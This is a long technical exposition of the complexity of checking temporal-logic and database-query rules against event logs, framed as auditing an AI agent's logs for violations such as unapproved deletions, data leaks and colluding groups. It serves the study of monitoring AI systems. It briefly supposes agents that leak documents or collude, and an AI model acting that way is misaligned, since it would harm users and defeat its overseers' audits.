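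In *On the Complexity of Temporal-Logic Path Checking*, Bundala and Ouaknine (2014) extended the result to metric temporal logic, which adds time limits such as "within an hour". They also showed that evaluating a certain class of planar circuits reduces to LTL path checking, so closing the gap by improving the upper bound would also give a faster algorithm for those circuits than any known. In *Path Checking for MTL and TPTL over Data Words*, Feng, Lohrey and Quaas (2014) reported the same two bounds, and the gap still appears to be open.

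A small change in notation can remove the parallel speed-up. Bundala and Ouaknine showed that adding "exclusive or" (one or the other, but not both) makes path checking P-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem in P and therefore probably impossible to parallelise well. The sequential program needs only one more row for each "exclusive or". Rewriting the operator with "and", "or" and "not" is possible, but each use copies both of its parts, so 20 nested uses can produce about a million copies.

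### Checking a run that has not ended

An operator may want a verdict while the agent is still working. Running the table algorithm on the events so far gives an answer that later events can change. For example, G(request → F deliver) is false while a request is outstanding and becomes true once the delivery occurs.

In *From propositional to first-order monitoring*, Bauer, Küster and Vegliach (2013) therefore require a monitor to report a violation only if no continuation of the trace would satisfy the formula, and a success only if every continuation would. Deciding this is PSPACE-complete, because it includes deciding whether any trace satisfies a given formula. The difficulty again comes from the formula, so if the formula is fixed, a program can do this work once, before the agent starts, and then process each event in constant time.

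If the robot may run forever, no finite part of its log can settle whether every request eventually leads to a delivery. *Runtime Verification* (2026) reports that recognising rules that no finite log can settle is PSPACE-hard for LTL formulas about the future, and that the best known algorithm needs exponential memory.

### One trace and all runs of a program

LTL was designed to check every possible run of a program, which is harder than checking a single log. The object is then a graph whose points are the program's states and whose arrows are its possible steps. *The Tractability of Model-Checking for LTL* (Bauland, Mundhenk and colleagues, 2008) credits A. Prasad Sistla and Edmund Clarke with proving in 1985 that this problem is PSPACE-complete.

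A small graph can have an enormous number of runs. Suppose a program goes through 40 Boolean variables and sets each to true or false. The graph needs only 80 states, two per variable, but it has 2⁴⁰ runs, about a trillion. A clause such as "p or not q" becomes F p-true ∨ F q-false, where F means "at some point in the run". If we translate every clause of a 3-SAT formula this way and join them with "and", some run satisfies the result exactly when the original formula has a solution. Checking the result against any one run takes microseconds.

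Bauland and colleagues mapped which combinations of operators make the problem hard, and found an irregular boundary. The problem is easy for formulas built from "eventually", "always" and "or". It is NP-hard for formulas built from only "eventually" and "and", and also for formulas that use "until" alone, without Boolean connectives.

Orna Lichtenstein and Amir Pnueli showed in 1985 that a program can be checked in time exponential in the size of the formula but linear in the size of the program. On a trace, each event has one future, which determines the truth of every subformula. A program state can have many futures, so the algorithm pairs each state with every possible guess about which subformulas hold there. It connects two pairs if the program can move from one state to the other and the guesses fit together like neighbouring columns of the table. Then it searches for a path on which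 everything that "until" and "eventually" require happens. With 20 subformulas and a million states, there are about 10¹² pairs, which take 17 minutes to go through, compared with 20 milliseconds for a trace of a million events. The number of states can also be a problem, because when components run side by side, their state counts multiply.

This was the running time, 2 to the power O(k) times n, that Papadimitriou and Yannakakis hoped to match for databases.

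### Linear time with an enormous factor

A running time linear in the size of the object is of little use if the factor f(k) is large enough, and rules about the order of events are the standard example. Theorists call a trace with only labels and the relation Before a word or a string. Checking first-order sentences on words is no longer AW[*]-hard, and an algorithm can do it in f(k) · n steps, where k is the length of the sentence and n is the length of the trace.

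The same holds for monadic second-order logic, which adds variables for sets of entries. Unlike first-order logic, it can express "the number of emails is even", for example, by stating that some set contains the first email and every second one after it, but not the last.

The algorithm goes back to Julius Richard Büchi's 1960 work. It translates the sentence into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads the trace once, one event at a time. The deletion rule needs three states: "no approval yet", "approved" and "broken". Once the automaton exists, checking a million events takes a few milliseconds.

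Building the automaton can take far longer. A "there is" lets the automaton guess an entry or a set. A "not" requires an automaton without guesses, because one that fails after one guess might succeed after another. The usual way to remove the guesses is to keep track of every state the automaton could be in, which turns s states into as many as 2ˢ. "For every" means "there is no exception", so each switch between "there is" and "for every" can increase the number of states exponentially again. Starting from four states, the count can grow to 16, then 65,536, then a number with almost 20,000 digits.

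Grohe (2007) explains in *Logic, Graphs, and Algorithms* that no elementary function bounds the size of these automata in terms of the sentence's length. An elementary function stays below some tower of powers (2 to the power 2 to the power 2, and so on) of fixed height, but the towers here get higher as the sentence gets longer. This alone doesn't show that checking is slow, because another algorithm might avoid automata altogether.

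Frick and Grohe (2002), in *The complexity of first-order and monadic second-order logic revisited*, showed that if P ≠ NP, no algorithm checks monadic second-order sentences on words in time f(k) · p(n) for any elementary function f and polynomial p. The same holds for first-order sentences if FPT ≠ W[1]. Neither result assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

The proof translates a large 3-SAT formula into a long word and a very short sentence. Grohe's slides *The Complexity of First-Order and Monadic Second-Order Logic Revisited* show the encoding that makes this possible. It represents a number as a list of its binary digits, each with its position, and represents the positions in the same way, for as many levels as necessary. To compare two numbers, the sentence states that digits with equal positions are equal, and compares the positions by the same method one level down. Each level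 adds only a constant to the length of the sentence but allows exponentially larger numbers.

Suppose an algorithm's running time had a factor that was a tower of height 2. The translation would use a sentence whose length is proportional to log log log n, where n is the size of the 3-SAT formula. With base-2 logarithms, log log log n is 2 for a formula with 65,536 symbols. The tower would undo two of the three logarithms, and the algorithm would solve 3-SAT in polynomial time. The same argument works for every fixed height. The sentence uses a set variable to guess which Boolean variables are true. First-order logic has no set variables, and its lower bound needs the stronger assumption.

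Much of the difficulty comes from the relation Before. Without it, a sentence can refer only to labels and to the next entry, so each entry has at most two neighbours. For first-order logic on such objects, Frick and Grohe give an algorithm with a doubly exponential factor, 2 to the power 2 to the power O(k), and a matching lower bound. Removing Before doesn't help for monadic second-order logic, which can define the order from "next". *Model Checking Lower Bounds for Simple Graphs* (Lampis, 2013) proves that the factor remains non-elementary even if all entries have the same label, assuming E ≠ NE, a version of P ≠ NP for exponential time.

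### The same rule in two notations

On finite traces, LTL and first-order logic can express exactly the same properties. Benedikt, Lenhardt and Worrell suggest thinking of LTL as a "tractable syntactic fragment" of first-order logic. The formula ¬delete U approval, for example, becomes

∃x ( Approval(x) ∧ ∀y ( Before(y, x) → ¬Delete(y) ) )

Translating a formula directly into first-order logic turns each "until" into a "there is" and a "for every". A formula with 20 nested "untils" has about 40 rows in the table and takes 40 milliseconds to check on the log. Its translation has the same meaning but contains 40 quantifiers, which makes it impractical to check with a general first-order checker that doesn't detect that it came from a formula with "untils". Such a checker can use 40 nested loops, or build an automaton whose size may grow by one exponential after another.

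Translating first-order sentences into LTL doesn't get around Frick and Grohe's theorem. If a program could translate every first-order sentence into LTL in elementary time, the table algorithm would check first-order sentences with an elementary factor. So some short first-order sentences must have LTL versions that are extremely long or hard to find.

Even within temporal logic, a rule's length depends on the choice of operators. One example is the rule "every later event that agrees with the first event on labels 1 to 20 also agrees with it on label 0". Kuhtz and Finkbeiner cite a proof by François Laroussinie, Nicolas Markey and Philippe Schnoebelen that such rules are short with past operators but exponentially longer without them. If the length doubled with each label, a rule with 20 labels would have a million subformulas, and computing the table for the log would take 17 minutes instead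 of a fraction of a second.

### Rules that compare data in different events

The labels in LTL come from a fixed list, so a formula can refer to "a deletion" and "an approval" but not require both to concern the same file. Bauer and colleagues designed a first-order temporal logic for such rules and used it to monitor Android apps. Each event contains actions with data, such as sms(1234) for a text message to that number, and variables range over the data in the current event. If the first event of a log lists all the files, the rule "no file is deleted before its own approval" is

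∀f: file(f). ( (¬delete(f) U approve(f)) ∨ G ¬delete(f) )

The simplest method is to fill in one table for each file, which takes six seconds for 1,000 files and a million events. The number of variables is again an exponent in the running time, so a rule of the same length about pairs of files needs a million tables and takes 100 minutes, and one about triples takes 69 days.

For the rule about single files, a better program keeps a list of the approved files and reads the log once. Its memory use grows with the number of files, whereas the monitor for the plain deletion rule stores only which of three states it is in. Bauer and colleagues show that for some formulas no monitor can avoid such growth.

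This kind of shortcut probably does not exist for all rules. Suppose each event after the first records two files that the agent had open together. The rule "there are k different files such that every two of them were open together at some point" has k variables and one "eventually" for each pair. Checking it means deciding whether a graph has a k-clique, where the vertices are files and the edges are the recorded pairs, so first-order temporal rules are W[1]-hard to check.

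Early verdicts also become harder to give, because it is undecidable for this logic whether a violation is already certain, whatever happens next. Bauer and colleagues' monitor therefore gives only correct verdicts but sometimes misses one it could have given. A program can always check a finished log by trying all the values in it.

Feng and colleagues studied rules that compare numbers, such as account balances or disk usage. Metric temporal logic can compare the number at one event with the number at a later one. Path checking for this logic stays in NC if the numbers are times, which never decrease, but is P-complete for arbitrary numbers. A stronger logic, TPTL, can store a number in a register and use it at any later point, as in "after a backup, disk usage never rises more than 10 gigabytes above its level at that backup". Path checking for TPTL is PSPACE-complete when formulas can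 use any number of registers.

Registers slow down the table algorithm because the truth of a subformula now depends on both the position and what is in the registers. Each register can hold any of up to n different numbers from the log, so with r registers a row can have up to nʳ⁺¹ cells. On the million-entry log, filling a single row could take 17 minutes with one register and 32 years with two. A program can check the backup rule faster by remembering only the lowest level at any backup so far.

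### Rules that compare several transcripts

Some violations can be detected only by comparing traces. *The Complexity of Monitoring Hyperproperties* (Bonakdarpour and Finkbeiner, 2021) describes a leak in EDAS, a website for managing conference submissions. Its list of an author's papers had a column for each paper's presentation session. This column showed "not yet assigned" for accepted papers and was blank for rejected ones. Two other papers were officially still pending, but one had the note and the other a blank, so the author could work out both decisions by comparing their rows with the others.

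HyperLTL is LTL with variables for whole traces. In the formula

∀π ∀π′ ( G(inputπ ↔ inputπ′) → G(outputπ ↔ outputπ′) )

π and π′ stand for any two traces, and the rule is that equal visible inputs must lead to equal visible outputs. For an AI agent, a violation could mean that confidential data had influenced the answers.

Suppose the million entries are divided into 10,000 transcripts of 100 events each, and a rule has ten subformulas. Checking one combination of transcripts takes 1,000 steps.

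| Transcripts compared at once | Combinations | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10 milliseconds |
| 2 | 50 million | 50 seconds |
| 3 | 167 billion | 46 hours |
| 4 | 4 × 10¹⁴ | 13 years |

These figures count each group of transcripts once, which is enough if the rule treats all the transcripts in a group alike. Otherwise the program has to try each group in every order, which multiplies the time for groups of four by 24.

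A monitor for a single-trace rule can discard a transcript after checking it, but a monitor for HyperLTL has to keep old transcripts because a new one may conflict with any of them. *Monitoring Hyperproperties* (2018) presents ways to save work, such as discarding transcripts that can no longer affect the verdict, analysing the rule to avoid unnecessary comparisons, and storing common beginnings only once. For the input–output rule above, a program can also sort the transcripts by their inputs and check that all those with the same inputs have the same outputs, which takes much less time than comparing all pairs.

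Bonakdarpour and Finkbeiner prove that if the transcripts form a tree, with common beginnings stored once, checking any fixed HyperLTL formula needs only logarithmic memory, no matter how often the formula switches between "for every" and "there is". As with first-order logic, this memory bound gives little information about running time, since the program may still have to go through every combination of transcripts.

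If the object is a program instead of a set of transcripts, the formula refers to all the program's possible runs, and each further switch between "for every" and "there is" can add another exponential. The complexity is then non-elementary, as it is for first-order sentences on words.

Compressing the transcripts can also make checking harder. If the storage system merges common endings as well as common beginnings, the tree becomes a graph in which paths split and join again. Such a graph can store a trillion transcripts in about 80 states if there are 40 places where a transcript can take one of two forms. Bonakdarpour and Finkbeiner show that on these graphs, even a fixed formula with one switch between "for every" and "there is" can be NP-hard or coNP-hard to check. CoNP-hardness is the equivalent of NP-hardness for showing that no counterexample exists.

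## Rewriting a specification so that it is cheaper to check

Two specifications with the same meaning can differ enormously in checking time, as the translation of LTL into first-order logic showed. Rewriting a rule so that it is faster to check is therefore worth trying before looking for a faster machine. Database theory offers two ways to do this. One arranges the atoms of a query in a tree, and the other reuses one variable for several entries in turn.

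### A test for acyclic queries

A conjunctive query is acyclic if its atoms fit into a tree in which the atoms containing any one variable are connected. The test needs only the text of the query. Durand and Grandjean, in *The complexity of acyclic conjunctive queries revisited*, state it as two rules to repeat for as long as possible:

1. Delete an atom if another atom contains all its variables.
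2. Delete a variable if it occurs in only one atom.

The query is acyclic if nothing is left at the end. Take the rule "some email used an entry that had used a confidential file":

∃x ∃y ∃z ( Email(x) ∧ Used(x, y) ∧ Used(y, z) ∧ Secret(z) )

Used(x, y) absorbs Email(x) because it also contains x, and Used(y, z) absorbs Secret(z) because it also contains z. The absorbed atoms are deleted. Now x and z each occur in only one atom, so they are deleted too. The two remaining atoms contain only y, so one absorbs the other, and then y is deleted. Attaching each deleted atom to the one that absorbed it produces the tree, which here is a chain from Email(x) to Secret(z).

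The triangle query fails the test. Each of its three variables occurs in two atoms and no atom contains all the variables of another, so neither rule applies. Adding a condition can make it pass. Suppose the log also stores triples of entries from the same conversation, and the query also requires x, y and z to form such a triple. The new atom contains all the variables of the other three, so those can be removed. A program can then read the list of triples once and look up three links for each.

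### Yannakakis's algorithm on eight entries

In 1981 Mihalis Yannakakis published an algorithm that checks acyclic queries by deleting rows that cannot belong to a match. We can run it by hand on the query above, using a log with eight entries and six links. Entry 1 is the only confidential file, and entries 6, 7 and 8 are emails. Used appears twice in the query, so the algorithm works with two copies of that table.

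| Link | Survives as Used(y, z) | Survives as Used(x, y) | x is an email |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | yes | no | |
| (4, 2) | no | no | |
| (5, 3) | no | yes | no |
| (6, 4) | no | no | |
| (7, 3) | no | yes | yes |
| (8, 5) | no | no | |

The algorithm starts at the Secret end of the chain. In the copy for Used(y, z), it keeps the links whose second entry is confidential, which leaves only (3, 1). So y must be 3, and the algorithm keeps only (5, 3) and (7, 3) in the other copy. Entry 5 is not an email but entry 7 is, so the answer is yes.

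A check can stop here. To list all matches, the algorithm goes through the tree in the other direction, as Papadimitriou and Yannakakis describe, and deletes links such as (5, 3) that fit everything on one side but nothing on the other. Each remaining link belongs to at least one match, so the algorithm can assemble the matches without running into dead ends.

Each pass reads one table and sets or looks up marks on entries. On the million-entry log, the check takes a few milliseconds, compared with 32 years for three nested loops. The number of steps is proportional to the length of the query times the number of rows. Checking for a chain of exactly 1,000 links therefore takes 1,000 passes, or a second or two. Yannakakis's algorithm is this fast because it never stores combinations. In the earlier example, joining two tables produces 250 billion chains through one entry, but the algorithm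 puts only a single mark on that entry.

### Adding "different from"

Tree-shaped patterns are often too easy to satisfy, because two variables can stand for the same entry. Suppose an auditor suspects that the agent leaked a document in pieces, and looks for three emails of which the first two share a source and the last two share another:

Used(x₁, y₁) ∧ Used(x₂, y₁) ∧ Used(x₂, y₂) ∧ Used(x₃, y₂)

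A single email with a single source makes this true, so the auditor has to add that all five entries are different. If each "different from" counts as an atom, every two variables now share an atom and the query is as cyclic as a 5-clique. The same happens with ordinary business questions, such as Papadimitriou and Yannakakis's example of finding employees who work on two different projects, which becomes a triangle.

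"Different from" conditions make checking harder when the query can be as long as the database. The query for a path that visits every point of a graph exactly once is a chain with "different from" between every two variables, and deciding whether such a path exists is NP-complete. However, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis proved that acyclic queries with "different from" are fixed-parameter tractable in the size of the query, which helps when the query is short. They used colour coding, which Noga Alon, Raphael Yuster and Uri Zwick had developed for finding paths.

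A program gives every entry one of five colours at random and looks only for matches with five different colours. Entries with different colours must be distinct, so the program never reports a false match. It also needs to store only the colours used by a partial match, not the entries. It follows the pattern from x₁ to x₃ and stores, at each entry, the sets of colours on partial matches that end there. An entry never has more than six such sets, and one colouring takes about 15 million steps on the log.

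Most colourings miss the match, because the probability that its five entries get five different colours is only 5!/5⁵, or 3.8%. Trying 78 colourings gives a 95% chance of finding a match if one exists. Trying about 350 reduces the risk of missing it to one in a million. This takes five seconds, compared with 3 × 10¹³ years for five nested loops. An auditor who can't accept any risk can use a prepared list of colourings in which, for every set of five entries, at least one colouring gives them five different colours.

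For k variables, the chance that a colouring works is above e⁻ᵏ, so the number of colourings needed depends on the query and not on the data. The original algorithm takes f(k) · n · log² n steps. Durand and Grandjean removed the logarithms, so the time grows linearly with the size of the data.

### Adding "less than"

Papadimitriou and Yannakakis also showed that evaluating acyclic queries is W[1]-hard if the queries can use "less than" comparisons, as in "some employee earns more than their manager".

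The proof translates k-clique into a query with k separate chains, one for each member of the clique, and each chain runs through its member's links. The chains share no variables, so the query is acyclic, but it still has to ensure that the link from member 1 to member 2 in the first chain is the same as the link from 2 to 1 in the second. The proof stores each link in both directions and gives each direction a low and a high number. It chooses the numbers so that the only low number that can lie between a direction's two numbers is the low number of the same link in the opposite direction. Two "less than" conditions can therefore enforce the match without a shared variable.

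Rules about a log easily run into this problem, since Before(x, y) is "less than" on the positions of the entries. But Durand and Grandjean proved that checking stays as fast as for plain acyclic queries if every comparison concerns variables in the same atom or in two neighbouring atoms of the tree, with at most one comparison for each pair of neighbours. An example is "an approval came after some email that used a confidential file". The program only has to store the latest approval and compare each such email with it. If the approval must also come before some other entry, the latest one may be too late, and storing any single approval may not be enough.

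### Patterns that are almost trees

The earlier ring of four different relations is cyclic, but checking it is much easier than finding a large clique:

Used(x, y) ∧ Copied(y, z) ∧ Edited(z, w) ∧ Reviewed(w, x)

A tree decomposition groups the variables of a query into overlapping sets, called bags, and arranges the bags in a tree. The variables of each atom must all appear together in some bag, and the bags that contain a given variable must form a connected part of the tree. The ring can be decomposed into two bags, {x, y, z} and {z, w, x}. Treewidth is the size of the largest bag minus one, in a decomposition that makes this number as small as possible. It is 1 for a tree, 2 for a ring, m for an m-by-m grid and k − 1 for a k-clique.

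A program can compute a table for each bag and then treat the bags as the atoms of an acyclic query. For treewidth w, each table has up to n^(w+1) rows, so any fixed limit on treewidth makes checking polynomial in the sizes of both the query and the object.

Grohe, Schwentick and Segoufin, in *When is the evaluation of conjunctive queries tractable?*, showed that for relations with two places, this is the only kind of pattern that helps. Their result applies to any family of graphs and all conjunctive queries whose variables are connected like one of them. Assuming FPT ≠ W[1], but not ETH, these queries are fixed-parameter tractable exactly when the treewidths in the family have an upper limit, and in that case they can also be checked in polynomial time. The result concerns families that allow every choice of relations. A particular query can be easier than its shape suggests, like the ring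 in which all four atoms are Used.

The proof uses Neil Robertson and Paul Seymour's theorem that graphs of large treewidth contain large grids, after some neighbouring points are merged. A grid can describe a k-clique if each of the first k rows stands for one member of the clique and each column for a pair of members. Each row is assigned a point of the graph being searched, and each column a link. The database contains a crossing only if the row's point is an end of the column's link exactly when the row's member belongs to the column's pair. Neighbouring crossings must have the same point if they are in the same row and the same link if they are in the same column, so the query is true only if the graph has a k-clique.

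Treewidth overestimates the difficulty when relations have many places. One atom with ten variables puts all ten in one bag, so the treewidth is 9, although checking the atom takes one pass over its table. Hypertree width therefore counts the atoms needed to cover each bag, and adds a technical condition that makes good decompositions easier to find. Acyclic queries have hypertree width 1, and a query of hypertree width w takes about m^w steps.

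For the ring, using hypertree width instead of treewidth already helps. The treewidth method uses tables with n³ rows, which would take 32 years on the log. Two atoms cover each bag, so the hypertree width is 2 and the check takes m² steps, or 17 minutes.

### Splitting the data

The 17 minutes still come from using the same decomposition for all the data. *Guanaco* (Abo Khamis and Chen, 2026) describes a database on which this works badly. Each relation links one central entry with 500,000 others, in both directions. At least one table has 250 billion rows, whether the bags are {x, y, z} and {z, w, x} or {w, x, y} and {y, z, w}.

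Suppose instead that the program separates entries with many links from the rest. Call y heavy if it has more than 1,000 links in Copied, and w heavy if it has more than 1,000 in Reviewed. With a million links per relation, fewer than 1,000 entries can be heavy in each sense. The program fixes each heavy y in turn, which opens the ring into a chain, and checks the chain in a few passes, then does the same for each heavy w. In the remaining case, where neither is heavy, each y is linked to at most 1,000 values of z and each w to at most 1,000 values of x, so both bags have at most a billion rows. Each case takes about m^1.5 steps, or a second, apart from small factors.

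Marx's submodular width is the exponent that this kind of splitting achieves. To define it, let a function g assign a size to every set of variables, on a logarithmic scale where a table with m rows has size 1. The function must satisfy four conditions:

- g is 0 for the empty set.
- g is at most 1 for each atom.
- g never decreases when a set grows.
- g(X) + g(Y) is at least g(X ∩ Y) + g(X ∪ Y), which is the property called submodularity.

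For each g, the best decomposition is the one that minimizes the largest value of g on any of its bags. The submodular width is the maximum of these minimum values over all g. For the ring, it is 3/2.

Marx proved that checking a class of conjunctive queries is fixed-parameter tractable if their submodular widths are bounded, and not otherwise. The proof of the second half assumed ETH, which no longer supports it. This makes no difference for queries over relations with two places, such as the links in the log. Setting g(X) to half the number of variables in X shows that their submodular width is at least (treewidth + 1)/2, so it is bounded exactly when treewidth is, and the theorem of Grohe and colleagues covers them.

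The 2026 algorithms simplify the first half. An earlier algorithm, PANDA, runs in time about m to the power of the submodular width, but it manipulates inequalities from information theory and breaks the query into many rules that it solves separately. *Jaguar* works directly on the query. It tracks the table sizes and splits or joins tables where those sizes violate submodularity. Guanaco is even simpler and repeats three operations: it deletes rows without partners, splits tables in which some values have far more partners than average, and joins two tables. Neither algorithm lowers the exponent. Their main advantage over PANDA is that they are easier to understand and implement.

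### Using a variable more than once

A chain of five links has six entries, and the obvious query has six variables. Two are enough if the query reuses a name as soon as it no longer needs the old entry:

∃x ∃y ( Used(x, y) ∧ ∃x ( Used(y, x) ∧ ∃y ( Used(x, y) ∧ ∃x ( Used(y, x) ∧ ∃y Used(x, y) ) ) ) )

A program evaluates this from the inside out, marking the entries that used something, then those that used a marked entry, and so on. Vardi showed in 1995 that a sentence with k variables can be checked in about its length times nᵏ steps, because the program needs at most nᵏ values for each part of the sentence. With k fixed, the expression complexity of first-order logic falls from PSPACE to P. Phokion Kolaitis and Vardi proved that a conjunctive query can be written with k reusable variables exactly when its treewidth is below k.

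Unlike tree decompositions, reuse also works with "for every" and "not". The rule "every email used an entry that had used only approvals" has three quantifiers but needs only two variables:

∀x ( Email(x) → ∃y ( Used(x, y) ∧ ∀x ( Used(y, x) → Approval(x) ) ) )

One pass over the links finds the entries that used only approvals, and a second finds the emails that used none of them. This takes a few milliseconds. The same method doesn't work for the rule about revoked approvals, because its inner clause places a revocation between an approval and an email and so refers to three entries at once.

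*A Fine-Grained Dichotomy for Bounded-Variable Query Evaluation* (Nakamura and Uezato, 2026) gives faster algorithms for a sparse log. Apart from a factor exponential in the length of the sentence, checking takes about m steps for two variables and about m^ω steps for three. With ω = 9/4, the three-variable check takes nine hours on the log. The paper also proves that, for every k ≥ 4, some sentences with k variables need almost mᵏ steps, assuming the Sparse MAX-3-SAT Hypothesis. This hypothesis concerns finding the largest number of clauses that one assignment can satisfy when the number of clauses is proportional to the number of variables.

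That assumption fails along with ETH. A 3-SAT formula of proportional length can encode the number of satisfied clauses, so the new satisfiability algorithms also find the maximum number of satisfiable clauses far faster than the assumption allows. The lower bound for four or more variables therefore rests on a false assumption. The algorithms for two and three variables are unaffected.

### Limits of rewriting

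No algorithm can find the smallest number of variables that a rule in first-order logic needs. One exists for queries built from "there is", "and" and "or", but the rewritten query can be very long because the standard method first removes each "or" by writing out every combination of alternatives. Berkholz and Chen (2019), in *Compiling Existential-Positive Queries to Bounded-Variable Fragments*, proved without any unproved assumption that exponential growth is sometimes unavoidable. Their proof turns a formula with few variables into a circuit without "not" gates that detects cliques. The formula must be long because such circuits must be very large.

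The explicit bound is 2 to the power n^(1/14), where n is the length of the original query. Ignoring constant factors, this is only about 6 for a query with a million symbols. The theorem rules out a rewriting method that always keeps queries reasonably short, but it gives no reason to expect a real policy to grow much.

Recursive queries are another exception. Vardi proposed an NP algorithm for fixpoint queries with a fixed number of variables. *The Fixpoint Bounded-Variable Queries are PSPACE-Complete* (Dziembowski, 1996) showed that the algorithm works only for some of these queries, and that the problem is PSPACE-complete even with two variables and a fixed database of three entries. The limit on variables doesn't restrict the number of tables that a query defines. To evaluate a quantified Boolean formula with 60 true-or-false variables, a query can store each variable's value in a separate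 table and use 60 nested definitions to go through the 2⁶⁰ combinations of values.

If the number of tables also has a fixed limit, the expression complexity drops to a class inside LOGSPACE, but the combined complexity remains PSPACE-complete. So the two measures, which usually coincide, are provably different here.

### How wide real queries are

Whether these methods help in practice depends on the rules that people write. The largest body of evidence comes from SPARQL, a query language for data stored as triples such as (Paris, capital of, France). *An Analytical Study of Large SPARQL Query Logs* (Bonifati, Martens and Timm, 2017) collected 180,653,910 logged queries, of which 56,164,661 were valid and distinct. *HyperBench* (Fischl, Gottlob and colleagues, 2020) combined queries from many sources and computed their hypertree widths. It also reported the widths from the SPARQL study and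 from a later study of queries to Wikidata, the database behind Wikipedia's fact boxes.

| Collection | Queries | Acyclic | Width 2 | Width 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPARQL logs, queries with three-variable atoms | 6,959,510 | 6,959,416 | 86 | 8 |
| Wikidata logs, one type of query | 1,915,550 | 1,325,545 | 590,005 | 0 |
| HyperBench, queries from applications | 1,113 | 673 | 432 | 8 |
| HyperBench, random queries | 500 | 36 | 68 | 396 |

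Most of the other conjunctive queries in the SPARQL logs had only two variables per atom. All but one had a treewidth of at most 2.

Fischl and colleagues included 424 SPARQL and Wikidata queries because they were cyclic, so the third row overstates how common cyclic queries are. Only 16 of the other 689 queries were cyclic. The random queries were similar in size to the real ones, so short length alone does not explain low width.

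Bonifati and colleagues warn against concluding that wide queries are unimportant. More than half of the queries that retrieve data or test a fact contain at most one triple, and 91% contain at most six. Even queries of width 2 can be slow in ordinary software. In their experiment on a graph with 100,000 points, the database PostgreSQL failed to finish many ring-shaped queries within five minutes, while chains ran noticeably faster.

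These findings probably carry over to safety rules that prohibit a specific sequence of actions. "No email may use an entry that used a confidential file" is the negation of the four-atom query above, so a program can search for a violation, and the rule holds if it finds none. People tend to describe such sequences as chains with a few side conditions, as they do when looking up facts.

For other safety rules the evidence is much weaker. HyperBench measured only the conjunctive core of each query. It dropped "different from" conditions and discarded nested queries that referred back to the outer query, which SQL uses to express many requirements such as "every email has its own approval". Rules about order add comparisons, and rules against collusion may describe cliques, groups in which everyone communicated with everyone else. A better comparison for a complicated policy may be HyperBench's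 1,090 constraint problems from practical applications, which have the same logical form as conjunctive queries. None was acyclic, and only a little over 60% had a width of at most five.

The width depends only on the rule, so an auditor doesn't have to rely on such statistics. The HyperBench software needed less than a second on average to test the queries from applications for width 1 or 2.

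## Which large objects are easy for every short specification

Restricting the object instead of the specification can also make checking fast. Even a rule with ten variables is easy to check on a log whose entries have labels but no links, because a program only has to count the entries with each combination of labels. Which other kinds of object are easy for every first-order sentence, so that checking a sentence of length k takes f(k) · nᶜ steps?

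Theorists ask which classes of graphs are easy for every short specification. A class is usually an infinite set, such as all planar graphs (those that can be drawn on paper without crossing lines) or all logs that a particular system could write. A theorem about a class describes how the checking time grows as its members get larger. An auditor who wants to use such a theorem has to know a property that all the system's logs share.

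### Sparse graphs

Detlef Seese showed in 1996 that first-order checking takes linear time on graphs in which no point has more than a fixed number of links. This is possible because first-order logic is local. Haim Gaifman proved that every first-order sentence is equivalent to a combination of statements of the form "there are j points, far apart, whose surroundings have a certain property", where the surroundings extend to a radius that depends on the sentence. If no entry in the log has more than three links, at most ten entries lie within two links of any entry (including itself), so a program can examine each entry's surroundings in a constant number of steps.

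This method fails if 500,000 entries used the same configuration file, because the file's surroundings then contain half the log. But once the program has labelled the entries that used the file, it can delete the file without losing information, and what remains may be simple. Grohe, Kreutzer and Siebertz turned this idea into a game in *Deciding first-order properties of nowhere dense graphs* (2013). In each round, a player called Connector picks a point, and the game continues on the points within distance r of it. The other player, Splitter, then deletes up to a fixed number of these points and wins if none are left.

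Splitter wins in two rounds on the configuration file and its 500,000 users by deleting the file and then the entry Connector picks next. If 1,414 entries are all linked to one another, every remaining entry stays within reach, so a Splitter who deletes ten entries per round needs 142 rounds. A class of graphs is nowhere dense if, for every radius r, Splitter can always win within a fixed number of rounds, with a fixed number of deletions per round, however large the graph is. Planar graphs, graphs of bounded treewidth and graphs with a limited number of links per point are all nowhere dense.

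Grohe and colleagues proved that on every nowhere dense class, first-order checking takes O(n^(1+ε)) steps for any ε > 0. With ε = 0.1, the log takes four million steps, or four milliseconds, times a factor that depends on the sentence. For nowhere dense logs, this result covers the rule "ten files together fed every email", which takes 3 × 10⁴³ years with the general method for sparse logs. Frick and Grohe's lower bound for traces without Before applies here, so the factor must be at least doubly exponential in k. *A Rank-Preserving Gaifman Normal Form* (2026) simplified the proof but did not change the running time.

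The theorem doesn't extend to recursive rules. Siebertz and Vigny note that even a very restricted logic that can follow chains of any length is AW[\*]-hard to check on planar graphs with at most three links per point. Courcelle's theorem of 1990 covers a stronger logic, with variables for sets of entries, but only on graphs of bounded treewidth.

### Why a small number of links is not enough

The running log has only one link per entry on average, but this doesn't make it easy to check. Even if every entry used at most two earlier entries, we could encode any graph by writing one entry for each point and then, for each edge, a later entry that used both of its ends. The rule "there are k entries such that, for every two of them, some entry used both" is then true exactly when the graph has a k-clique. A graph with 1,000 points needs at most 500,500 entries and 999,000 links, so a log of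 this size is large enough to encode any graph with 1,000 points.

The original definition of nowhere dense classes, by Jaroslav Nešetřil and Patrice Ossona de Mendez, accounts for this trick. It requires that, for every r, there is a limit on the size of the cliques obtainable by deleting parts of a graph and merging connected pieces of radius at most r into single points. In the log above, merging each edge's entry with one of the edge's ends restores the original graph, so the cliques have no size limit.

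This settles the question for classes closed under deleting points and links. Grohe and colleagues report that earlier work had shown first-order checking is not fixed-parameter tractable on any such class that is not nowhere dense, assuming FPT ≠ W[1].

### Classes that cannot encode every graph

Some dense graphs are easy too. In a graph where every two points are linked, all points are alike, so checking any first-order sentence is trivial. But deleting links from such graphs can produce any graph, so a theory of classes closed under deleting links does not help with them. Researchers therefore turned to hereditary classes, which need only be closed under deleting points. This suits logs, since a property such as "every entry used at most two earlier entries" remains true when someone removes entries.

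The dividing line for hereditary classes is called monadic dependence. A class is monadically independent if there is a single formula φ(x, y) and a fixed number of labels with which we can build every graph from some member of the class. To build a graph, we label the member's points, draw a new link between x and y wherever φ holds, and delete the points we don't need. A class is monadically dependent if no formula can do this. The logs in which every entry used at most two earlier entries form a monadically independent class, with the formula "some entry used both x and y".

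If a class can encode every graph, checking is probably hard on that class, because we could check a sentence about any graph by encoding the graph in a member of the class and replacing "x and y are linked" with φ throughout the sentence. Jan Dreier, Nikolas Mählmann and Szymon Toruńczyk proved in 2024 that first-order checking is AW[\*]-hard on every hereditary class that is not monadically dependent.

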